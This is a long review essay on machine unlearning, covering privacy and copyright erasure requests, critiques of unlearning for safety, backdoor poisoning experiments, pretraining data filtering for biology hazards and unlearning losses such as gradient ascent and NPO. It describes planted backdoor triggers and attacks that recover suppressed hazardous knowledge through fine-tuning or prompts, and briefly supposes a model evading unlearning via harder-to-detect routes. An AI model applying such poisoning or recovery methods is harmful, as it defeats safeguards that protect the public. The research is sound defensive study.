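Suppose a private individual uses privacy law to ask a company to erase everything its model holds about her. Article 17 covers her personal data wherever it appears, so data removal may not be enough. If 60 documents in the training data mention her and the company finds only 40, it could remove the influence of those 40 perfectly and the model could still give her address. She also needs the company to remove what the model learned from the other 20, which is knowledge removal. If the company finds all 60, the two goals coincide.

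Even then, somebody has to decide which facts are about her. Liu asks whether unlearning Joe Biden would include the colour of his cat. The 60 documents will also contain facts about her employer or her town that the model learned from other sources too, and a retrained model would keep those. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built the *DUSK* benchmark to detect methods that erase such shared knowledge or fail to remove the target fully. The philosophical paper *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget*, by Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, argues that it is currently unclear whether the technical methods fit the ethical goals cited for them. Her request illustrates this, since she presumably cares about what the model can reveal and has little interest in which documents it learned from.

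The distinction between data removal and knowledge removal therefore does not match the distinction between compliance and safety, because some compliance requests need knowledge removal and some safety work needs only data removal. For instance, a developer who has identified every example that an attacker planted in the training data wants the model that training would have produced without them.

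The hardest case is a capability that the model did not learn from any identifiable part of its training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the example of making a toxic molecule, which a model may work out from ordinary chemistry. T would then have to include much of the chemistry in the corpus, and the reference model would be useless to chemists. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude capabilities that people cannot specify through a set of examples, such as edge detection, the ability of an image model to find the outlines of objects, which it could learn from almost any photograph. A post on the forum LessWrong, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, makes a related criticism of unlearning research in general. It argues that much of the field's intuition rests on a softer version of the belief that a model stores its capabilities in discrete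 pieces, though nobody explicitly holds that belief.

A developer worried about misuse may not need the reference model. Matching its 30% score on the virology questions is not enough if a model with that score could still help someone cause an outbreak. But if a model that scores 45% would already be useless to that person, lowering its score to 30% makes it less helpful to legitimate biologists without making it safer. How much knowledge the developer must remove depends on what an attacker could do with what remains. Neither definition includes an attacker who tries to recover the knowledge, though for preventing misuse that attacker matters more than any retrained model.

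## The view that unlearning cannot deliver what either purpose asks

Some researchers doubt that unlearning can achieve its legal or safety goals. Cooper, Bogen and colleagues, who work in computer science, law and policy, argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (NeurIPS 2025) that unlearning cannot by itself make a generative model safe or compliant with copyright or privacy law. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls privacy and legal compliance unlearning's "most viable application" but argues that unlearning fails to control dangerous abilities.

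### Five mismatches between aims and methods

A developer can respond to unwanted information by removing data or by suppressing outputs, including with filters that check each answer before the user sees it. Cooper and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people expect of these methods and what the methods do. They think people expect removal to suppress outputs, suppression to remove data, and both to control things outside the model.

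Suppressing a model's outputs is not a substitute for removing data from it. Suppose a company trained a model on medical records it had no right to use, then added a filter that blocks any answer quoting them. The records still affect the model's parameters, so the filter probably doesn't satisfy a law that requires the company to take them out of the model.

Removing data does not guarantee output suppression either. A company could delete every document that contains a woman's phone number and retrain the model, but the model would still have learned from other phone numbers and could produce hers. This is a weak example of harm, because a user learns little from a number produced by chance unless the model also connects it with its owner.

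A stronger example is CommonCanvas, a model that generates images from text. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, under which the owner permits reuse, so the training set contained no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings. Cooper and colleagues treat it as a ready-made retrained reference. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it still produced a figure that a court could find substantially similar to him. The developers had selected images by licence and not by subject, so the training set included people's own photographs of the character, for example from Disney World. The case shows that a character can survive the removal of his owner's files, but not that a model can draw a character it has never seen.

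Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, repeated the test on a version of CommonCanvas, using SpongeBob SquarePants, and got recognisable pictures of him. They say he was absent from the training data, but a large collection of freely licensed photographs could easily include SpongeBob toys or costumes.

A model's outputs depend on what the user types as well as on the model itself. Suppose a company retrains a model without one person's records but keeps the records of people who resemble her, all of whom may have consented. A user enters her address and demographic details and asks about her health. The model combines these details with patterns learned from the other people's records and reveals a condition she had kept private.

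Controlling a model's outputs does not control what people do with them. Someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule may need an explanation of only one reaction, and the same explanation would be harmless if given to a chemistry student.

The last mismatch is that removal and suppression have side effects. To stop a model from drawing anything too close to Mickey Mouse, a developer might have to make it forget other cartoon mice. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that dangerous and legitimate scientific tasks share vocabulary and reasoning pathways, so changing the parameters to make a model worse at one tends to make it worse at the other.

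### What this means for copyright, privacy and safety

US copyright law protects how a work expresses something, but not its ideas or facts. Courts decide case by case whether two works are "substantially similar", and Cooper and colleagues point out that no formula lets a program do the same. Some copying is also lawful, as in parody, and an unlearning method cannot take into account what a user intends to do with a picture. A filter that blocks Spiderman must have been trained to recognise him, so the information stays in the system even if unlearning removes it from the model.

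They also warn courts against treating a retrained model as evidence. An AI company accused of copying might retrain without the artist's work, show that the new model still produces similar pictures, and claim that her work did not cause the resemblance. But other people's copies or adaptations of her work may still be in the training data. An artist who shows that the outputs changed after retraining has a better but still inconclusive argument, because training is partly random and the pictures might have differed anyway.

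In privacy law, the difficulty starts with finding the data. If a man asks a company to delete his photographs from the training set of an image model, someone must decide whether that includes family pictures, or street scenes in which he is in the background. The software that searches for him will make mistakes. California's consumer privacy law also gives companies 45 days to answer a deletion request, or 90 with an extension.

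The law sometimes accepts suppression. In 2019, the EU's highest court held that Google had to stop showing certain links in searches for a person's name on its European sites, but did not necessarily have to delete the information from its storage. In other cases, the law covers more than the training data. California's privacy regulators treat inferences about a person as her personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of her. A company that has deleted every record about her may therefore still have duties concerning what its model can infer.

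For safety, developers can identify some of the material to remove, such as data on the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, but most dual-use topics have no clear boundary. Cooper and colleagues think that removing all high-school chemistry, from which someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules, would probably go too far. Yoon and colleagues raise the same question about bombs, where a developer must choose whether to block only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. Even a well-chosen removal can fail if a user pastes the removed information into the prompt, because the model can then reason about it.

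### Rebuilding dangerous abilities from harmless knowledge

Barez and colleagues reach their conclusion about safety by distinguishing knowledge from capabilities. Knowledge, such as a fact or a pattern, is fairly local. A capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields, so it depends on parameters spread across the model.

Suppose a developer makes a model forget one way of synthesising a toxic chemical but preserves its general knowledge of reactions and its ability to plan a synthesis, so that legitimate chemists can still use them. If the model reasons well enough, it may work out the forgotten route again or find a different one. Similarly, a model that has forgotten a particular exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, might rebuild it from basic programming concepts.

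The developer could also remove the ingredients, but they are useful for other things, which is the dual-use premise of the argument. Details of a security flaw help both the attacker and the engineer who has to fix it, so whether the knowledge is dangerous depends on who has it. Unlearning changes the model for both of them. It can also weaken the model's other safeguards, because a model that no longer understands a kind of security flaw may be unable to spot and avoid it in new situations. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be only one part of a wider approach to safety, and that researchers need other ways to control capabilities.

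This view depends on the empirical claim that the model retains enough to rebuild what the developer removed. Barez and colleagues describe how this could happen but do not measure how often it does. They also suggest that a model might respond to unlearning by finding new synthesis routes that are harder to detect, but they give no example.

The claim is probably more plausible in some fields than others. An exploit follows from how a program works, and a model that can run code can test its guesses. Growing a pathogen depends partly on details that people learned by trial and error in laboratories, which a model is less likely to deduce from a textbook. Better reasoning should make it easier for a model to rebuild what was removed, so a removal that is adequate for one model may be inadequate for its successor. The most direct test is to filter the dangerous documents out of the training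 data and see what the model can still do.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a benchmark released in August 2026, tests whether a model can recover a forgotten fact by reasoning from others, which is a smaller version of the problem. It covers six kinds of reasoning, including chaining several facts together, using another name for the same thing, and ruling out the alternatives. A model that has forgotten who led a laboratory might still know that there were two candidates and that one turned the job down. But recovering one fact in a few steps is much easier than rebuilding a laboratory procedure, so a model's failure on this benchmark would be only weak evidence that it could rebuild one.

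### Is deletion the tractable case?

Barez and colleagues think deletion is viable because it targets specific, identifiable examples. They rank targets by how hard it is to trace a behaviour back to the training data. Individual examples are the easiest, followed by knowledge spread over many examples, knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts, and then abilities that arise from several basic skills.

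Cooper and colleagues find problems even at the easy end of this ranking. They say that the examples are hard to identify and that there is no practical way to remove them. Exact methods such as SISA have to be in place before training begins, so they can't be used on an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. Most methods with weaker, probabilistic guarantees were designed for older kinds of machine learning and take a great deal of compute on large generative models.

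It is also hard to prove to a customer that her data are gone. Alkhatib and colleagues cite a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a dishonest company can produce a training record that omits her data but contains exactly the same parameter updates as a run that used them. This undermines the record as proof, though it doesn't prevent an honest company from deleting the data.

The disagreement is partly about what to compare deletion with. Barez and colleagues say that deletion is easier than controlling capabilities, and Cooper and colleagues give no reason to doubt that. But Barez and colleagues also concede more than "most viable" suggests. They note that the law treats data as either deleted or not, while tests of unlearning can give only probabilities. They also warn that when requests arrive one after another, each round of unlearning starts from a model that previous rounds have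 damaged, which matters a great deal to a company with millions of customers.

The more important difference is in what privacy requires. Barez and colleagues write that privacy needs algorithms that can remove specific facts about a person and stop the model from generating private information. Both go beyond deleting a known set of records. If a woman is entitled to a model that won't disclose her health status, a model that infers it from data about similar people fails in the same way as one that rebuilds a synthesis it was made to forget. Both models reach a forbidden conclusion from permitted information. The main argument of Barez and colleagues against unlearning for safety therefore also applies to this part of privacy.

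Deletion is easier when a person objects to the use of her records, for example because she never consented to it, than when she objects to what the model can reveal. Cooper and colleagues accept that removing the records might be enough to satisfy some requests of the first kind, and that it may not matter if the model can still infer things about her from data that others agreed to share. Barez and colleagues group both complaints together, which makes compliance look easier than it is.

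### Does removal have to be perfect?

Neither paper says that developers should give up on unlearning. Cooper and colleagues doubt that the technology will improve much soon, and they advise judges and policymakers to decide what counts as a reasonable best effort in each area of law. If a company removes the data it was asked to remove and suppresses related outputs, a regulator might not seek a huge fine when the model still produces something similar. But they reject the hope of a model that can do "everything but X", which they compare to expecting a general-purpose computer that nobody can use for fraud.

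Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, cite both sceptical papers and respond that researchers should improve unlearning "instead of abandoning it". They find a tolerant standard in the EU's AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems ask developers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" and to leave only an "acceptable" remaining risk. For a diagnostic model trained on mislabelled scans, for example, finding and unlearning some of them could be enough if the model became accurate enough, though they cite studies suggesting that partial removal can backfire.

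This answers only part of the sceptics' case. Marino and colleagues deliberately exclude the GDPR, so their argument does not help a company facing a deletion request. Knowledge of weapons mostly falls under a different part of the Act, which requires developers of the most consequential general-purpose models to "mitigate" systemic risk. That wording doesn't require perfect removal, but it doesn't specify how much removal is enough.

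For safety, the usual reply is that imperfect suppression can still be useful alongside other safeguards. If suppression fails on 10% of dangerous requests and a separate filter also misses 10%, only 1% would get past both, assuming the failures are independent. In practice they probably overlap, since a disguised request may fool both, but the combination should still be better than either alone.

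*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, supports a limited version of this reply. It finds that most methods can reliably suppress behaviour, which defends against people who can only send prompts and do not adapt their attempts. Where attackers may have access to the model itself, a developer needs the knowledge to be removed, which the survey finds "no current method reliably provides". As Cooper and colleagues note, an open-weight model lacks the system-level filters that a company can put around its own service. So open-weight models, where removing knowledge would be most valuable, have the fewest other safeguards to back up suppression.

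*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) accepts both papers' criticisms of unlearning and proposes checking who the user is. Experts would sort sensitive topics into categories, and a classifier would detect which category an answer belongs to. Someone asking about gene-editing protocols might have to prove their identity, and someone asking which features of viral surface proteins antibodies recognise might need a biosafety certificate. The system would also make it harder to get a dangerous answer by splitting the question into several innocent-looking ones. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The proposal addresses the dual-use premise directly, since the model keeps the knowledge and only some people can use it. However, it depends on the company controlling access, and nobody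 has tested it.

Alkhatib and colleagues respond by replacing the standard. They argue that researchers should stop trying to match a retrained model and should instead guarantee, statistically, what the model outputs. If a grader counts right answers, their definition requires:

Pr[right answer to a retained question] ≥ 1 − α

Pr[no right answer to a forget question] ≥ β

With α at 0.05 and β at 0.99, the model must answer at least 95% of permitted questions correctly and fail on at least 99% of forbidden ones. Outsiders can check this with a set of test questions, without retraining a model. A developer could use the same form of guarantee for private facts and for hazardous knowledge, with a different grader for each.

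Alkhatib and colleagues concede that data-protection law mainly regulates how companies process data, so a guarantee about outputs may not satisfy it. They leave that problem to separate work on the parameters. The guarantee also assumes that users' questions resemble the test questions, and an attacker will look for ones that don't. They think statistical methods designed for changing data can handle this. Even if the guarantee holds, a 1% failure rate would give someone who asked 1,000 forbidden questions about ten right answers. One right answer is enough to reveal where a particular person lives, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would probably need many answers that fit together.

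## Does deleting training data remove the knowledge?

Even perfect deletion removes only what the model could not have learned from the rest of its data, as in the invented case of the 100 virology papers. A company could therefore become good at honouring deletion requests without knowing how to remove knowledge of weapons.

Two groups of experiments help show how much deletion removes in practice. In one, researchers deleted some of the bad examples from image classifiers' training data. In the other, they removed nearly everything on one topic before training a language model.

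### When a developer finds only part of the bad data

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) defines corrective unlearning as repairing a model after its developers discover that someone tampered with the training data, when they can find only some of the tampered examples. In one test, the researchers altered 500 of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, adding a few white pixels to the bottom right corner and changing the label to class zero. A model trained on this data learns to put any picture with the white pixels in class zero.

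Goel and colleagues then removed between 10% and 100% of the altered photographs and retrained from scratch each time. Retraining gave the best result of any method when all 500 were removed, but no improvement when fewer than 80% were. Altering only 100 photographs at the start gave similar results. A developer who found 350 of the 500 photographs would leave 150 among nearly 50,000, enough to teach the model the shortcut again even though retraining had removed every trace of the 350.

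*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also acknowledges that retraining is no longer the gold standard in this setting, and that the task gets harder when a smaller share of the examples is identified. Most fast unlearning methods have the same problem, because they use the remaining data to preserve the model's abilities, and that data still contains the undiscovered examples.

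One method, selective synaptic dampening, did much better. It shrinks parameters that matter far more to the forget set than to the rest of the data. It removed the shortcut when Goel and colleagues gave it only 50 of the 500 photographs, though the model's accuracy on other pictures fell by about nine percentage points. It failed completely on a second kind of tampering, in which half the cats were labeled "dog" and half the dogs "cat". This is probably because the shortcut was concentrated in a few parameters, while the confusion from the swapped labels was spread out. Goel and colleagues found that a few parameters in the white-pixel model were up to 800 times as important to the forget set as to the other data, while no ratio in the cat-and-dog model reached 200.

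Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain why a few leftover examples do much more damage in some cases than in others. They sort bad data by its regularity, meaning how much the examples have in common. The white-pixel photographs are highly regular, so a model can learn the whole pattern from a handful of them and apply it to new pictures. Randomly mislabelled photographs have no common pattern, so if a developer misses some, the model gets only those photographs wrong.

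They tested three levels of regularity and ten levels of discovery, from 10% to 100%, with 1,000 corrupted photographs each time. On average, a small unrepaired classifier labeled 35% of the corrupted photographs correctly, and a retrained one labeled 54% correctly. Both got about 90% of ordinary test pictures right. Their own method, REM, reached 81% on the corrupted photographs. It adds spare parameters to the model, steers whatever the known bad examples have in common into them, and then removes those parameters. What the model learned from similar undiscovered examples tends to go into the same parameters. The sharpest failures, which don't show up in the averages, come when the corrupted data is highly regular and the developer has found little of it.

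One person's record usually resembles the random mislabelling. If a company misses it, that record stays in the model, but the company's deletions for other people still work. A topic is closer to the white pixels, since many documents teach the same basic facts and any of them can restore what the others taught. Privacy has cases like this too, such as the woman whose company found only 40 of the 60 documents that mention her. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that the pattern extends to language models, where fairly simple techniques can limit word-for-word copying but concepts are hard to keep out. Their experiments cover only image classifiers, though, and each corrupted photograph had a known right answer to restore, which knowledge of pathogens lacks.

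A developer can also try to find the missing examples. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that traces a model's misbehaviour on one or more inputs back to the training examples responsible. Retraining the model without them removed several kinds of poisoning. This requires access to the full training set and the budget for another training run.

### Withholding a whole topic from the start

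O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, came closer to testing the removal of a whole topic. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only how strictly they filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. To build the filters, they used another language model to list the specialised terms in thousands of papers from WMDP's biology forget set, which Li and colleagues had collected. The strictest filter dropped every document containing two or more of those terms. A gentler one sent such documents to a small classifier and kept those it labelled harmless. They tried several combinations of the two. The main mixed version used the strict filter for the first 500 billion tokens and the gentler one for the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific and instructional text. Using the gentler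 filter throughout gave similar scores.

They scored the models in two ways. The first test used four-option WMDP questions, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. The second, a cloze test, hid the options and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on either test.

| Filter | Documents removed, main phase / final phase | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average of four general tests |
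|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict throughout | 8.4% / 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict, then gentler | 8.4% / 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the cloze test, the filtered model showed essentially none of the unfiltered model's knowledge. On multiple choice, it kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of what remained may be test-taking skill, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. The strict filter barely changed general ability. It lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 1.7 points and changed scores on the other general tests by no more than a point. Building and running the filter took at most 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

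The loss of knowledge also persisted through further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the papers the filter had targeted, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as the best models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. They were the most resistant to every attack but one, which altered the model's internal states during the multiple-choice test.

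A second test better shows whether the knowledge was gone or only hidden. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which teaches no dangerous biology, quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous material after training. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models, because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

Deleting the data removed most of the knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, but they deleted far more than a deletion request would name. They started with 24,453 labelled papers and removed more than one in twelve documents from a collection of at least hundreds of millions. The keyword list extended the deletion from the labelled papers to other documents, which is the kind of generalisation Triantafillou and colleagues require of an unlearning algorithm. O'Brien and colleagues did not train a model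 with only the 24,453 papers removed, so we can't tell from their results how much that narrower deletion would have achieved.

The filter must have missed some relevant documents, but these did not restore the knowledge the way the leftover photographs restored the white-pixel shortcut. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because scientific facts are precise and each comes from only a few documents, so a model that never saw those documents has little to work from. They suggest that a model can pick up a shortcut or a general tendency from a few examples because it needs no precise information. If they are right, a filter that misses a few documents would mostly let in elementary facts that appear everywhere, and would still keep out the specialised details that matter most to a weapon-maker.

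O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. They stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the full WMDP biology test. That model scored only about 11 points above chance on the cloze test, which left little room for filtering to lower the score. A more capable model knows more and can reason better from what remains. All the results concern one topic, and the tests use questions about published biology as a proxy for the ability to cause harm. Ten thousand steps is also not much for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get, since producing the WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000.

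### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

A model can use information it never learned in training if that information is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues, who cite *Ununlearning* (Shumailov et al., 2024) for this point, tested it by writing 1,000 questions that were hard for a layperson to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models, which had not been trained on the topic, did well when the prompt included the abstract.

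Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented them from using a supplied abstract to answer questions, because it interferes with how a model processes text on the topic, wherever the text comes from. But no model withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right abstract could also read it without the model, so the help may be small. The help would be larger if the model could connect many papers or turn them into a plan, which the study's questions did not test.

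The same behaviour does not mean that a deletion request has failed. If a user pastes a woman's phone number into the prompt, a model retrained without her records will repeat it, and so will a perfectly unlearned one. But a developer trying to keep a model from helping a weapon-maker cannot close this gap by changing the training data. The behaviour can also be useful, because a company that runs its own model could filter out a topic and then let the model consult a database on it for verified researchers. This would be a variation on Wybitul's proposal to check who the user is.

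### Abilities and tendencies that outlast the data

Filtering has worked less well on behaviour than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of the training data of models with fewer than two billion parameters. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

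They also tried to strengthen their filtered models by training them on false biology written by another model. This did not help, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge questions. They suspect that text that merely sounded like biology taught the models enough about the subject to guess better, which is a reason to treat small differences on such tests with care.

Editing a model after training can leave a behaviour in place even when the forget set contains the examples that taught it. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the forget set contained only poisoned examples. Existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour the poison had caused, across several kinds of attack and model. Yoon and colleagues conclude that tests should include new tasks that depend on the same ability.

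These results are about toxicity, planted shortcuts and wrong labels. They don't show whether a model trained without a dangerous subject can use related subjects to work out a procedure in the missing one, which is the possibility that most worries Barez and colleagues.

### Before training or after it

Filtering takes little compute because it happens before training. Developers already know they don't want a model to help with pandemic pathogens, so they can write the keyword list before training starts. O'Brien and colleagues report that several leading developers have mentioned filtering out harmful material, but that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filter worked.

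A request for erasure usually arrives after the model has been trained. The person may not know that a company has her data until the model outputs it, and by then the company must edit the model or pay for another training run. It can easily leave her records out of the next model, but that doesn't change the one already in use. If the current model is open-weight, people will have copies the company cannot change.

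The division is not complete. A company can remove unlicensed text before training, as CommonCanvas's developers did with images. Safety teams can also learn of a problem only after training, when they discover that someone has poisoned the data or that a harmless-looking subject has become dangerous because models have become better at using it. O'Brien and colleagues describe a middle course, in which Lee and colleagues trained small new models on filtered data to imitate an existing one. The unwanted ability stayed suppressed through 500 steps of fine-tuning, but this method still requires training another model, and theirs had at most 500 million parameters.

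Filtering is therefore good evidence that a model can lack a body of knowledge while keeping its general ability, and researchers can use filtered models as a reference for judging unlearning. But filtering does not give a company a way to remove that knowledge from a model it has already trained.

### An experiment that would settle it

Goel and colleagues varied the share of bad data that a developer finds, but only in image classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues used language models, but tested only filters aimed at the whole topic. A decisive experiment would train the same language model on the same corpus several times, withholding a single item, then everything from one source, then everything on one topic.

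In virology, the item might be a single paper, the source might be a publisher that has withdrawn its licence, and the topic might be everything the strict filter catches. Removing one paper would probably change a model less than the random variation between two training runs. To measure the effect of single items, researchers could add 1,000 invented patient records to the corpus, each appearing once, and withhold a random half from training. They would give every model the same tests of whether it can recite the withheld text, answer questions about facts in it, and solve new problems in the field. They would also count how many fine-tuning steps each model needed to catch up with one trained on everything.

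If withholding the publisher's papers removed a tenth of the topic's documents and about a tenth of the model's advantage over guessing, then settling a licence dispute this way would make the model measurably less dangerous, and better methods of data removal would gradually improve safety. If the score instead stayed flat until nearly the whole topic was gone, as it did for the white pixels, a method could delete data perfectly and still be useless against misuse. The answer may well differ between common and rare facts, so the questions should include both.

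O'Brien and colleagues released an unfiltered model and several filtered ones, so models for the two ends of this comparison exist at one size. Each condition in between would need a new training run. Larger models would need the same comparison, since they may be better at inferring the withheld information.

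## How the shared methods work

Most of the methods for altering a finished model, whether the target is private records or virology, fine-tune it on a loss with two parts, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write in this common form:

minimise L_forget + λ · L_retain

L_forget falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and L_retain rises as it gets worse on the retain set. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much worse the model may get on the retain set in return for forgetting. If λ is 2, a change to the parameters that lowers the forget loss by 1 and raises the retain loss by 0.4 counts as progress, because the total falls by 0.2. If λ is 3, the same change raises the total by 0.2, so training moves away from it.

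Many methods use one of two retain losses. One is ordinary training on the retain set, which lowers −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the text. The other is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the original model's. If the original model gave "Paris" a 70% chance of coming next and the retain text does say "Paris", ordinary training pushes the probability above 70%, while the KL penalty keeps it near 70%.

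Neither half of the formula includes the retrained reference. Researchers may aim to match it, and may test against it on a benchmark that supplies one, but the fine-tuning uses no measure of how close the model is to it.

### Running the training backwards

Gradient ascent is the simplest forget loss. Ordinary training lowers −log p, and gradient ascent removes the minus sign:

L_forget = average of log p over the forget set

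Ren and colleagues trace the idea to unlearning for classification models. Jang and colleagues applied it to language models in 2022 to protect privacy. The argument for it is that if training on a passage moved the parameters one way, moving them back should give roughly the retrained reference, a model that never saw the passage.

Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. Cutting p, the probability the model gives to the answer it should forget, from 10% to 1% lowers the loss by 2.3, cutting it from 1% to 0.1% lowers it by another 2.3, and so on without limit. The push also gets stronger as p falls. A model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. For a one-token answer, the gradient pushing that token's score down has size 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01.

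In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent alone to make a model forget 5% of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. The model's general ability soon fell to zero and it ended up writing gibberish, an outcome they call "catastrophic collapse". Its resemblance to a reference model retrained without those authors improved briefly, then worsened. On the easier task of forgetting 1%, the resemblance peaked at the sixth training step. A developer could stop at the peak, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when it came, and outside a benchmark there is usually no reference model to compare against.

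*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model, after gradient ascent, answered a question about the professions of an author's parents by repeating the word "always". This answer received a perfect score on three standard measures of forgetting.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L = average of log p over the forget set − λ · average of log p over the retain set

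Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, credit the added retain term to work from 2022, and it aims at the same reference. The term limits the damage without removing its cause, because the forget term still has no lower bound. Li, Wang and colleagues cite findings that the forget term comes to dominate the updates. Ren and colleagues describe a remedy by Bu and colleagues that rescales the two gradients (the directions in which each term would move the parameters) to the same length before combining them. If the forget gradient is 50 units long and the retain gradient is 2, their plain sum mostly follows the forget gradient, but after rescaling they count equally.

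### Training in a replacement answer

A developer can avoid the missing floor by training the model *towards* something. TOFU's creators, Maini and colleagues, tried the phrase "I don't know" in 2024:

L_forget = average of −log p("I don't know") over the questions in the forget set

This method is ordinary training with the answers replaced. Zhang and colleagues treat it as one case of a broader loss that accepts any uninformed reply, including the plausible substitutes that Eldan and Russinovich wrote into the Harry Potter text. The loss reaches zero when the model gives the replacement with probability 1, so training can converge. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call such methods convergence-based, and gradient ascent and its relatives divergence-based.

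A model can easily lower this loss by saying "I don't know" to everything. Only the retain loss discourages this, and Zhang and colleagues observed models giving that reply to commonsense questions. Zare Zade and colleagues add that the forgetting often fails to carry over from answering questions to completing text. A model that says "I don't know" when asked for a woman's address might still complete the sentence "She lives at" with the address.

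This method aims only to change behaviour, and Ren and colleagues class it as suppression. It is also close to refusal training, which safety teams already used on dangerous questions. The Center for AI Safety's page *The WMDP Benchmark* presents unlearning as an improvement on that kind of safeguard, because a model that has only learned to refuse still has the knowledge.

### Why negative preference optimisation is steadier

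Zhang and colleagues took their fix for gradient ascent from alignment research, which tries to make models behave as people want. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred to the other. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, measuring both against the model's probabilities before this training. Zhang and colleagues treated each forget-set answer as a rejected answer with no preferred partner and dropped the other half of the formula. This leaves negative preference optimisation, or NPO:

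L_forget = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β)

Here r is the current probability of the unwanted answer divided by its original probability, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Unlike log p, this loss cannot fall below zero. With β at 1, it starts at 1.39 and has fallen to 0.19 by the time r is 0.1, so reducing r further can lower the loss by at most another 0.19.

Zhang and colleagues show that each NPO update is a gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight:

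weight = 2r^β / (r^β + 1)

When β is 1, this is 2r/(r + 1). Suppose the original model gave a one-token answer a probability of 0.9. The table shows the downward push on that token's score as the probability falls.

| Current probability | r | Push from gradient ascent | NPO weight | Push from NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
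| 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Gradient ascent and NPO start out identical. Once an answer is a hundred times less likely than it was, gradient ascent updates the model about ten times as strongly as at the start, and NPO about a fifth as strongly. The difference matters because all the examples and the model's other abilities share the same parameters. Gradient ascent keeps changing those parameters to suppress answers that are already gone, while NPO mostly stops doing so and acts on the answers that remain.

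β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β at 0.1, the weight at r = 0.01 is still 0.77, and as β approaches zero NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in a simple two-class model, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to its logarithm. After ten times as many steps, gradient ascent has gone about ten times as far, while NPO has added only a roughly fixed distance. The proof requires forget examples that are nearly unrelated to one another, and no more of them than the model has input features. So it supports the explanation but guarantees nothing about a language model.

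The stated goal is to match the retrained reference, and one experiment suggests how NPO could approach it. Zhang and colleagues expected a stronger retain loss to preserve general ability. They were surprised that raising its weight from 0 to 2 also made the model's answers about the forgotten authors more like the reference's, although raising it to 5 undid some of the gain. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts. The model then writes a fluent sentence with the wrong details, as a model that never saw the author would.

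NPO still has no term that depends on how a retrained model would behave. Suppose the original model gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 and a retrained model would give it 0.5, because the answer is easy to guess. NPO should then stop when r is about 0.56 (0.5/0.9). Its weight at that point is still 0.71, so it keeps lowering the probability well below 0.5.

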